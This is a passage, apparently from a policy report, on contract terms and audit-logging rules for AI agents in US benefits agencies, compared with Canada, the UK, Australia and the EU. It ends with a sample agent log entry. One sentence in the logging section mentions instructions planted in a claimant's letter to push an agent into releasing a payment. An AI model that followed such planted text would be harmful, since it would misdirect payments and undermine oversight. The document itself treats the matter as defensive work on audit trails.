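Standard commercial terms usually let a vendor keep and learn from information about how customers use its product. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, explains that a promise not to train on a customer's data does little to prevent this. A vendor that never reads a prompt can still learn a lot about an agency's priorities from a jump in activity or the tasks that staff keep abandoning. GSA has spent most of 2026 trying to decide which kinds of usage information belong to the government.

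The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government ownership of all "data outputs", including logs and metadata. It excluded technical data such as processing times and counts of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes), but only if the data contained no government data and no "government usage context". Neither the March draft nor the June draft defined that phrase. The vendor would have been the first to apply it, inside its own systems. Tillipman noted that the June draft didn't require the vendor to record how it classified data, so the government might never learn that the vendor had made a decision it could question.

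Some companies asked GSA to exclude system-generated metadata and logs from data outputs altogether, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of public comments. GSA partly agreed. Its final definition of data outputs excludes "technical system-level generated information", along with the vendor's preexisting material and other companies' proprietary data. GSA also defined Government Usage Context as one or more records that exist because the government used the model under the contract. The records must also either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Tillipman had proposed a very similar test.

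That test is meant to limit what vendors learn about the government. An investigator wants to find out what the software did, and a record can be crucial for that without revealing anything about how the government works. Suppose the agent's software cut off the claimant's letter after the first page because the request was too long, and the second page explained the wage mismatch. The entry recording the cut explains why the claimant lost the money, but the vendor could reasonably call it technical information because it describes only how the system performed.

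Applied to the whole trace, the final clause seems to work out like this:

| Item in the vendor's trace | Likely status | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| The letter, the wage records and the caseworker's request | Government data, as inputs | What the agent had to work with |
| The agent's summary of the letter and its draft notice | Government data, as outputs | Whether the agent misread the letter |
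| The agent's standing instructions | Mixed: the vendor's if it wrote them before the contract, the government's if it wrote them for this agency | Why a wage mismatch led to a hold |
| The entry showing that the software cut the letter | Doubtful | Why the agent missed the second page |
| The model version that answered | Doubtful | Whether a recent update was to blame |
| Token counts and processing times | Probably the vendor's, unless they reveal the agency's work | Whether the whole letter reached the model |

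If the letter is 1,500 tokens long and the model received only 800 tokens in total, the token count alone proves that part of the letter was missing.

The definitions leave several questions open. In the earlier drafts, technical data lost its exclusion if it contained usage context. Wiley quotes the final exclusion without that condition, so a contracting officer should check whether the condition is still there. It would matter because a month of token counts could reveal an agency's workload, even though a single count reveals nothing about the agency. It is also unclear how significant an inference has to be to count as "material". Tillipman also asked whether usage context should mean use by one agency or by the government as a whole, which a reference to "the Government" doesn't settle.

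Owning the trace also doesn't guarantee that it will survive. At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including copies, backups and derivatives, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The contractor must therefore destroy the trace of claim 5512 if it counts as government data, and may destroy it anyway to save money if it doesn't. An agency that establishes ownership but forgets to export the trace could be worse off than if it didn't own it, because the contractor could then have chosen to keep it.

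### A summary of the steps

Paragraph (f) of the GSA clause, which Zava quotes, deals with traces more directly. For an agent, the contractor must supply a summary of the intermediate actions, the model chosen for each task, the sources the agent retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to get this through a documented software interface that includes an administrative audit trail. GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so an investigator should treat it as a list of what the software did and look elsewhere for the reasons.

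The contractor must provide this summary only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. In March, GSA had told contractors that the system "must summarize" its steps, give a rationale for each choice of model, and supply links and relevant excerpts for the sources it used. The final wording spares vendors from promising what their products can't do, but it also lets a vendor provide less if its system records less. If a required function doesn't exist when the contract begins, the clause allows best-effort development and an interim substitute.

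A summary may leave out the one detail that matters. "Reviewed correspondence; found wage discrepancy; placed hold" fairly describes what the agent did to claim 5512, but it would be just as fair if the agent had never received the second page. Zava advises private buyers to pull one summary during a trial and look for what is missing. An agency could also plant a known mistake, such as a letter with an unreadable page, to test whether its staff can detect it from the summary.

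### General records rules and cloud security logs

Federal contracts already include recordkeeping rules, but the government wrote them mainly to check what it was paying for. Part 4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook on purchasing, includes the rules on keeping contract files. Contractors have traditionally had to keep records available for three years after final payment. The standard terms for larger commercial purchases also let GAO examine records directly pertinent to the contract during that period.

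However, those terms don't require a contractor to create or keep records for GAO that it wouldn't keep in the ordinary course of business or under some other law. If the integrator routinely deletes traces after 30 days, GAO can't examine any older than that. The right to examine records also belongs to GAO, so the benefits agency can't use it to answer a claimant. The government is rewriting the regulation, so an agency should read the version in its own contract before relying on these terms.

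GSA's inspector general can audit contractors too. GSA's *Subpart 542.70* (2026) lists the aims as determining a contractor's financial condition, the adequacy of its accounting system, and its integrity and reliability. These audits may be able to cover more than finances. According to a May 2025 copy of GSA's rules on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes regulations, contracting officers could modify one audit clause to define a specific area of audit if GSA's lawyers and inspector general agreed. GSA has since revised that part of its rules, but if the option survives, an agency could ask for AI traces to be such an area.

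A cloud vendor may also point to its authorization under FedRAMP, the program that sets security requirements for cloud services used by federal agencies. FedRAMP requires logs in which each entry shows what kind of event happened, when and where it happened, what caused it, how it ended and who was involved. These logs would help if someone suspected an engineer at the integrator of altering the record of claim 5512. But like the security logs that OMB requires, they don't have to contain prompts or answers.

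FedRAMP's rules may not determine how long contractors must keep logs either. Its Revision 5 requirements tied the retention period to M-21-31, a logging memorandum that OMB has since rescinded, so an agency should specify the number of months in the contract. GSA's March draft required contractors to preserve logs for 90 days, but only after a security incident involving government data, which wouldn't normally include a mistaken hold on a payment.

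### False statements of compliance

Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement about its records to get paid. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee who knows about the false statement can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

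If the integrator attests that it keeps a full audit trail, switches the trail off in April to save on storage, and keeps sending monthly invoices, it may well be making a false claim. The government would have to show that the missing trail was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that this test is demanding, and that if an agency kept paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. An official who discovers in May that the trail is off should therefore object in writing before approving the next invoice.

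A specific promise, such as "we keep every trace for three years", is much easier to prove false than a promise to make "reasonable efforts". According to Koses, GSA's rules bar it from requiring certifications from contractors except where a statute allows them. This may be why the March draft required contractors to "certify" that they had deleted government data, while the final clause calls for written documentation. The change probably makes little difference to liability, since a company can lie in either document.

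### What industry objected to

Companies objected to the drafts partly over trade secrets. An integrator also can't promise evidence it doesn't control. A small firm that buys access to a model on standard terms may be unable to make the developer disclose the model's intermediate steps. The firm should still keep a log of its own agent's actions, since it can do that without anyone's permission.

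In June, GSA exempted trade secrets from the duty to supply documentation and expressly protected material that the contractor already owned, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency should be careful how much it lets a vendor classify as a trade secret. Idaho's health department claimed its entire budget formula as one. The trace of claim 5512 consists largely of the claimant's own letters and wages, so a vendor has a much weaker reason to withhold it than to withhold a model's training methods.

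PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, also complained about cost. It asked for a phased timetable and for relief from compliance burdens that could fall disproportionately. This is a particular worry for small firms, because a company with one $300,000 order needs much the same audit trail and due diligence file as a company with a hundred orders, but has far less revenue to pay for them. GSA did cap contractors' liability for the cost of shutting a system down if the government terminates an order for cause. The cap is 25 percent of the order, or $75,000 in this example. Contractors had three weeks between the announcement and the effective date, though the clause doesn't automatically apply to contracts they had already signed.

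The dispute over open-weight models was about who should carry the duties. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so an integrator can download the model and run it without the developer seeing a claim. PSC called the draft's obligations for these developers unworkable. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that principle. A company now counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data, so a developer that only publishes a model doesn't count. But GSA kept a stricter rule on foreign control. Contractors must pass those requirements down for open-weight models, though not for fully open models, whose code and training data are also public, or for other open-source components.

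An open-weight model can be better for an investigator because the integrator has the exact file it ran and can give the agency a copy. A developer that hosts its own model may change or retire it at any time.

ACT (2026), which represents app developers, welcomed the narrower scope of the June draft, while BSA, which represents software companies, still expected it to limit the government's access to advanced AI. Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that in October some earlier commenters were relieved by the final clause but worried about how it would work in practice. Tillipman objects more broadly to using contracts to govern AI at all, because an agreement between two parties lacks the permanence, public deliberation and accountability of a statute. The claimant in claim 5512 would have good reason to agree. If the integrator breaks its promise to keep the trace, the agency decides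 whether to enforce the contract, and the claimant generally has no say.

### Terms for investigating a decision two years later

Suppose the agent places a hold on March 3, 2027, the contract ends that September, and a court asks about the hold in March 2029. The agency will then have only what it already holds and what a former vendor still owes it. To be ready for that, it needs contract terms like these:

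1. The vendor records a full trace of every action that affects a person. The contract names the contents, including prompts, retrieved documents, outputs, errors, cut-off text and the model version, so that nobody has to argue about whether they are "technical".
2. The vendor delivers these traces to the agency's own storage every day, in an open format that the agency can read without the vendor's software.
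3. The vendor keeps anything it doesn't deliver for at least three years after the action, and stops any deletion within one business day of the agency's request.
4. The vendor supplies a dated history of every change to the model, the instructions, the thresholds and the filters, including the changes it considers minor.
5. At the end of the contract, the vendor deletes nothing until the agency confirms in writing that it has opened the exported files and found them complete.
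6. Every subcontractor that handles the agency's data accepts the same duties, and the agency can ask it for records directly if the integrator goes out of business.
7. Inspectors general, GAO and courts can see the traces and the instructions. Where the vendor claims a trade secret, a claimant's expert can see them under a confidentiality order.
8. For three years after the contract ends, the vendor provides an engineer who can explain the records, at an hourly rate fixed in advance.

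## How Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia require evidence

A US agency needs contract terms like these because no general US rule requires vendors to build AI systems that log their own operation. The European Union (EU) has passed such a rule, but it doesn't apply until December 2027. Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia rely on government policy, as the United States mostly does, and have put more work into assessing and describing AI systems than into logging what they do.

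| | Canada | United Kingdom | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Policy for the responsible use of AI in government | AI Act |
| What the public can see | The completed impact assessment for each system, and the findings of outside experts on riskier ones | A record for each tool in scope | A general statement from each agency, but not its list of uses | A database entry for most high-risk systems |
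| Who reviews the risk | The department, with outside experts from Level II up | The standard itself requires no review | The agency, which reports high-risk uses to a central agency | The company that supplies the system, then the public body that uses it |
| What the system must log, and for how long | Its decisions, for as long as general records rules require | Nothing under the standard | The policy's main duties don't include logging | Events throughout its life, kept for at least six months |
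| What happens otherwise | The Treasury Board can impose management measures | No fine | Follow-up by the central agency | Fines, if the member state applies them to public bodies |

The EU's logging duty is the most important difference from the United States. The second is probably that Canada publishes full assessments, while the US inventory mostly shows only whether an agency completed one.

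### Which systems Canada covers

The Treasury Board, a committee of Canada's cabinet, sets management rules for federal departments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make or assist administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. About 97 institutions have to follow it, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canada, puts the number at about 400, but the government's guide is the better source. The Canada Revenue Agency, one of the agencies that people would most want the directive to cover, is exempt because of the law that created it.

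Within those institutions, the directive is much broader than the US high-impact label. A system is in scope if it gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include résumé screening that filters candidates for interview. A US agency can avoid the high-impact label for such a tool if officials review every application in full, but a Canadian department can't avoid the directive that way. Pilots are also in scope once they affect real clients.

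The directive also covers fixed rules if they replace or assist someone's judgment, so it might have applied to a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which OMB wouldn't count as AI. The guide exempts systems that only automate calculations or apply clear legal criteria. A department could argue that averaging someone's wages is only a calculation, but treating that average as proof of what the person earned in a given week is better read as replacing a judgment about evidence.

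### How Canada scores a system

Before a system goes into use, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score. The department fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77.

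The risk points add up to the raw score. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, which today means 62 of the 77, it deducts 15 percent from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 text, attached these duties to each level:

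| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25 percent | None | The system can make it | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50 percent | At least one expert | The system can make it | None |
| III, high | 51–75 percent | At least one expert | A person must make it | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100 percent | At least two experts | A person must make it | Treasury Board |

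The Treasury Board amended the directive on June 24, 2025. A draft of the changes, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept most of this table but proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II. It also proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and each human override of the system. An auditor could use those records to count overrides, the numerator of an override rate, without a special study.

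Public Services and Procurement Canada, which handles purchasing and payroll for the government, has published assessments that show how the scoring works. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant meant to reduce a backlog of pay cases prints points beside the answers, so an outsider can check how an answer affected the score. Another of the department's forms reports a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 37 and a final score of 46. The department evidently applied the 15% deduction, because 54 × 0.85 is 45.9. The system was rated Level II, so it needed at least one outside expert but didn't need a person to make the final decision.

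The department can't have used today's questionnaire, since 37 points is only 48 percent of the current maximum of 77, too low to earn a deduction. It probably used an older version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described as having 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Under the current version, the same 54 points would be 32 percent, which is still Level II.

The deduction matters much more near a boundary between levels. Suppose a fraud model has a raw score of 95, or 56 percent. With 61 mitigation points, it stays at Level III, and a person has to make the final decision. One more mitigation point lowers the score to about 81, or 48 percent, and the model drops to Level II, where it can stop payments by itself. The department might have earned that point by consulting more people, which is worth doing but doesn't replace a caseworker's review of the file.

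Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but it rewards ignorance on risk questions. A department that never found out how its vendor's model uses protected characteristics gets a lower risk score than one that found out and reported a problem.

A low level means few extra duties. The Government of Canada assessed a model that helps employment insurance officers decide which cases to handle first, and rated it Level I, with a raw score of 30. The department still had to publish the assessment, and it listed random manual spot checks among its own precautions. But the directive required no outside review at Level I, even though a claimant whose file keeps dropping down the queue may wait a long time for money.

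### What Canada's rules produce as evidence

At Level II and above, the department must publish the experts' review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. The Government of Canada (2025) confirms in a guide to these reviews that Levels II and III require at least one expert. The expert can come from a university, another public body or a company that the department pays, so some reviewers will be more independent than others. Still, because the public can read the findings, even a paid outsider has more reason to be careful than the colleague who writes OMB's independent review, which does not have to be published.

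Canada also addressed vendor-controlled software early. The 2023 directive required vendors to deliver every released version of their proprietary components to the department, which had to keep them. The government kept the right to test these versions, or have outsiders test them, for an audit, an investigation or a court case. An investigator could then examine the version that made a decision even if the vendor had since replaced it. This works well for a program that the department installs, but a company that hosts a large language model is much less likely to hand over a copy.

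The directive is less specific about logs. Departments must document the system's decisions and keep the data traceable, but the directive sets no retention period in months and refers departments to general rules on information management. The assessment also gives mitigation points for procedural safeguards, including audit trails.

Departments had until June 24, 2026, to make systems that predated the 2025 amendment comply with it, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board could respond to violations with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, but the 2024 draft omitted that passage.

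The best available study of what departments disclose examines a different document, the federal AI Register, which the government first published in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 institutions, and found that 86 percent were for internal use. The entries name vendors, data sources and capabilities, but give little information about the discretion staff exercise, the training they need or how they handle uncertain results. Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as a reliable tool, even though people may need to contest decisions that AI contributes to.

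The study examined descriptions of the systems and didn't audit them, so it can't show how many departments owed an assessment but never published one. The register can't show that either. Officials assembled it from existing material such as impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to Parliament, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Any system not mentioned in that material would be missing from the register.

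The province of Ontario has its own AI directive. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's audit *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a service that uses facial recognition to verify people who register for online services. The vendor's test reports had gaps, which the responsible ministry hadn't addressed.

### The United Kingdom's transparency records

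The British government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard around the start of 2022 as a common format for describing algorithmic tools to the public. In February 2024 it announced that central government departments would have to use the standard. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published that December, sets out which tools the requirement covers and how to protect sensitive information.

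A tool is in scope if it has a significant influence on a decision with public effect, or if it interacts directly with the public. A chatbot that answers questions about benefits is therefore in scope even if it isn't used to make decisions. The "significant influence" test resembles the one the Biden administration used in the United States and is easier to meet than "a principal basis". One published record covers a tool that issues rebates on energy bills automatically, so that people who don't know about the rebate still get it.

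The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers. The first is a short description for general readers. The second has more detailed fields, including the tool's owner, the reason for using it, its role in the decision, human oversight, the appeal process, the data used, identified risks, and impact assessments. These fields overlap considerably with an OMB inventory entry, but most call for a written explanation where OMB often accepts a "yes".

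A record describes a tool and contains nothing about individual cases. If the fraud model in the example were British, the claimant could learn from its record that a caseworker checks every flag, but not whether Lee checked the flag on claim 5512. The standard also doesn't require a new risk review or any logs, though other rules, such as data protection law, might require a department to produce them.

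Compliance is difficult to measure. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* says departments must publish a record "or show how you plan to publish" one, so a department with no records may still be meeting its commitment. Anyone can count the records in the public repository, but calculating a compliance rate also requires the total number of tools in scope. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) says departments had to map their own tools as the government phased in the requirement from March 2024. The total therefore omits any tool that a department overlooks or considers insignificant. American auditors found the same weakness in inventories that relied on offices to report their own AI.

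Organizations have used the standard very little where it is voluntary. It is voluntary for police forces, even though their tools can lead to arrests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a 2024 information request listed only two records from police forces, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from West Midlands.

### Australia's internal registers

After Robodebt, Australia had good reason to record who is responsible for an automated system. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, each agency has accountable officials for the policy as a whole. Each AI use in scope also has an accountable owner, whom the agency records in an internal register.

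Every six months, agencies must share their registers with the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the policy. According to the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, agencies must also estimate the risk of every AI use. Higher-risk uses need a full impact assessment, and agencies must review high-risk uses and report them to the DTA. The Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) explains how teams should assess a use against the country's AI ethics principles.

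Australian agencies must do the assessment during the design phase, whereas OMB only requires one before deployment. Assessing during design gives a reviewer a real chance to change the system, but the team has little or no test data at that stage. An auditor would also want to see a later assessment, so Canada's practice of assessing twice seems better than either approach.

The public can't see the register. Agencies instead publish a general statement about how they use AI, which is much less informative than a US inventory with an entry for each use. ANU Cybernetics, a group at the Australian National University, tracks these statements and how they change. One department reports standing approval for low-risk uses, such as drafting emails with Microsoft's Copilot, and requires an impact assessment and registration for anything beyond its central approvals. Outsiders can read about this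 procedure but can't find out which uses went through it.

The tracker also marks wording that comes from a template or appears in several agencies' statements. Some of these matches are trivial, such as a title that one statement shares with those of nine other agencies. The tracker also marks a standard sentence about what the policy requires, which agencies can reasonably copy. The marks are useful when they fall on a passage about what an agency does, since two agencies with different systems are unlikely to monitor them in exactly the same way.

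The Digital Transformation Agency, which is responsible for the policy, has a statement that seems inconsistent with it. In the statement, the agency tells its system owners to apply a pilot version of the government's AI assurance framework, and that instruction doesn't mention the newer assessment tool. The statement may just be out of date. No published audit yet shows how many agencies keep a complete register or finish their assessments on time.

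The policy is about AI, so it might not apply to another scheme like Robodebt, which used fixed rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) covers automated systems more broadly, but it is a guide to better practice and doesn't bind agencies as the policy does.

### The EU's duty to build logging in

The AI Act applies directly in all EU member states, to companies as well as public bodies. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The agent that put a hold on claim 5512 would probably count as high-risk.

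Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale, and monitor how it operates. The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A provider can't lawfully sell a benefits agent that keeps no such logs, whatever the customer's contract says.

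In the United States, a contracting officer has to negotiate for logging, and even under GSA's clause, a vendor whose product records less has to provide less evidence. Article 12 of the EU AI Act removes that advantage for high-risk systems by requiring that they be able to log events automatically.

The Act also requires providers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under this rule, the claimant who complained in June about the March 3 hold would have been in time, because the agency would have had to keep the logs until September. The logs could still be gone by the time a case reached court. Limiting the duty to logs "under their control" also leaves a gap, because the company that hosts the language model may have logs that the agency never receives.

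Public bodies have two further duties. Under Article 27, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. The assessment covers how and how often they will use the system, who it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how to complain. They must then notify a national regulator of the results, whereas a US agency can keep its assessment to itself unless OMB or an auditor asks for it. Under Article 49, public bodies must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. Entries for policing, migration and border control, which are among the most disputed uses, go into a section that the public can't see.

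Companies that break these rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. An agency that deletes its logs may therefore risk a large fine in one country and none in another.

None of this has been tested, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect. The amendment that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It moved the deadline for AI used in benefits, hiring, policing and similar areas from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. AI in products that already need safety certification, such as elevators, has until August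 2, 2028. There are no compliance figures yet, and the first ones may make public bodies look more compliant than they are, because the Act as passed in 2024 gave systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

Article 12 also lets providers decide much of what to log. It specifies the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and which people verified the result. For a benefits agent, the Act requires logs of relevant events but doesn't list them. Two providers could each consider their agent's logs adequate, even if only one agent's logs would record that the software cut off the second page of a claimant's letter.

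## What an AI system must log and how the log is protected

US agencies have no equivalent of the EU's logging duty. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 does not specify a log format or the fields to record. It directs agencies to develop processes for traceability "where possible" as part of ongoing monitoring. An agency that buys an AI agent for fraud work must therefore decide for itself what the agent should log. A sensible starting point is the questions that auditors, claimants and judges are likely to ask.

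### From questions to log fields

| Question | Log field | What it should contain for claim 5512 |
|---|---|---|
| Which inventory entry and impact assessment cover this action? | Use case number | The number of the fraud agent's entry |
| Which model produced the answer? | Model and version | The version that answered on March 3, even if the software only asked for "latest" |
| What general orders did the agent have? | System instructions | The exact text in force that day |
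| What task did it receive? | Input | The request to investigate the flagged claim |
| What information did the model have? | Retrieved documents | The wage records and letters, with the versions and pages that reached the model |
| What did the agent do along the way? | Tool calls and results | Each search or update, with its details and what came back |
| What did the model conclude? | Output | Its summary of each letter and the draft notice |
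| Who was acting? | User and agent identity | Lee's account and the agent's own account, in separate fields |
| What entitled the agent to act? | Delegated authority | The permission, its limits, its end date and who granted it |
| Did a person approve this? | Approval | A link to Lee's approval record and a fingerprint of the exact action |
| What happened to the claimant? | Final action | A 30-day hold, with the payment system's confirmation |
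| In what order did things happen? | Time and sequence | A time with its time zone, and a running number |

Every entry also needs an identifier that it shares with the other entries for the same task.

Entries in some of these fields can look adequate when they aren't. "Letter of February 20" doesn't adequately identify what was retrieved if the software cut off the second page. If a manager can edit a permission later, its number is not enough to show what authority was delegated, so the log should copy the limits as they stood at 2:15 p.m. on March 3. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the state of the delegation at the time of each call for much the same reason. It also recommends recording the access decision and the rule that applied. That would cover refusals, and a refused request to release a payment may be the first sign that someone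 has planted instructions in a letter.

An agency can't use the agent's configuration in place of any of this. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that only a record of the run shows what an agent did, since a configuration can show only what it could do. For example, settings that include an approval step for payment holds prove that the step existed, but not that anyone used it on claim 5512.

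Logging gets harder when one agent passes a task to another. Suppose the fraud agent asks a translation agent to read a letter in Spanish. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log entry for such a request, with the identities of both agents, the permissions used, the outcome, and the identifiers of the task and of the step that called it. Without these identifiers, an investigator would have no way to connect the translation in one log to the payment hold in another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the job of keeping such trails coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. For the benefits agency, that is the integrator, so the contract should include this duty.

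### What NIST's security controls supply

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, the catalog of security and privacy controls that federal agencies apply to their computer systems. Its "AU" family covers audit logs:

| Control | What it requires | What it leaves open for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | The agency chooses which types of event to log | Whether a model's answer counts as an event |
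| AU-3, content | Each entry shows what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who or what was involved | The prompt, the answer and the documents behind them |
| AU-8, time stamps | The system's clock dates each entry in a form that converts to universal time | Whether the integrator's clock agrees with the agency's |
| AU-9, protection | The system guards logs against unauthorized access, changes and deletion | What an authorized administrator might do |
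| AU-10, non-repudiation | The system can prove that a person, or software acting for that person, took an action | Which actions need this proof |
| AU-11, retention | The agency keeps logs for a period that fits its records rules | The length of the period |
| AU-12, generation | The system can produce entries for the events the agency chose | What to do about a product that can't |

The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 AU-3* summarizes the six things each log entry must establish. An entry such as "Payment update, 2:15:02 p.m., claims server, request from claims-agent, successful, claim 5512" would establish all six but would not explain the hold.

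Agencies can fix this with existing standards. The enhancement AU-3(1) requires log entries to contain whatever additional information the organization defines, and CSF Tools' *AU-3(1): Additional Audit Information* lists it in the baselines for systems with moderate and high security needs. An agency could define the fields in the table above as its additional information. This is probably the easiest way to get the fields checked, because the people who already check the system's security controls would have to check for them too. Another enhancement, AU-12(2), calls for a system-wide audit trail in a standardized format, as Cloudaware's *AU-12(2) Audit Record Generation* shows. That would help an agency whose agent, payment system and cloud host each keep a different kind of log.

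Non-repudiation is a bigger gap. NIST includes AU-10, the non-repudiation control, only in its baseline for systems with high security needs. That category is separate from OMB's high-impact label, so a high-impact fraud agent can run on a moderate system, where the baseline doesn't require proof that Lee approved anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that NIST's cybersecurity center has identified non-repudiation and the integrity of audit trails as gaps for agents, and has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

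NIST is writing AI versions of its controls, called overlays. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned five volumes, with the one on agents last, and expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The outline covers AI that makes predictions. It lists event logging, log review, and "accountability and traceability" as controls it may include, but doesn't explain how to adapt them. AU-10 isn't on the list, and the overlays assume a system in the moderate category. The outline does suggest giving software such as monitoring agents unique identities, which matters a great deal for checking logs.

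In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in the project's title, following an executive order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST had planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June, but the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists no document newer than the January outline.

### OpenTelemetry and the draft standards

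OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes the data engineers use to monitor software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that called it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the data source and the number of tokens. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, which can reveal a vendor's unannounced update. The token count can reveal that a letter the system wrote was cut off.

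OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless someone turns this on, because they are large and often sensitive. The details of each tool call are also optional. A default trace of the hold could therefore show that the agent used a tool called "place_hold" without showing the claim number or the length of the hold. A contracting officer who asks only for "OpenTelemetry support" may get a system that leaves out these details.

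As of April 2026, the conventions also had no field for an approval, for delegated authority or for the person on whose behalf the agent acted. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a commentary from a software company, rightly notes that the design suits people who debug software, but that someone looking for evidence of human oversight would find no matching event. An agency can add its own fields, but two vendors will probably name them differently. Greptime (2026) reported in May that the conventions were still officially in development, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers to their new location, so a contract should specify the version.

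Other standards are closer to what an auditor needs, but they aren't finished and don't yet bind any US agency. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a September 2026 draft on identity for AI agents. According to Zhao, the draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. One field is for the action requested, but none is for the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Zhao also lists an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft, and a European one that was awaiting approval.

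### One entry

For the hold on claim 5512, the agent's log might contain this entry (with invented and shortened hashes):

```json
{
  "trace": "T-88213",
  "sequence": 38,
  "time": "2027-03-03T14:15:02-05:00",
  "use_case": "BEN-0017",
  "agent": "claims-agent",
  "agent_version": "3.2",
  "model_answered": "vendor-model-2027-02-11",
  "instructions_hash": "7be1...04",
  "on_behalf_of": "jlee",
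  "authority": {
    "permission": "P-88",
    "limit": "holds up to 30 days, each approved",
    "expires": "2027-06-30"
  },
  "documents": [
    {"id": "letter-2", "hash": "c30d...9a", "pages_sent": "1 of 2"}
  ],
  "tool": "place_hold",
  "arguments": {"claim": 5512, "file_version": 7, "days": 30},
  "approval": {"id": "A-20417", "action_hash": "3c9f...e1"},
  "result": "hold placed, payment system receipt 771904",
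  "previous_hash": "a81b...77"
}
```

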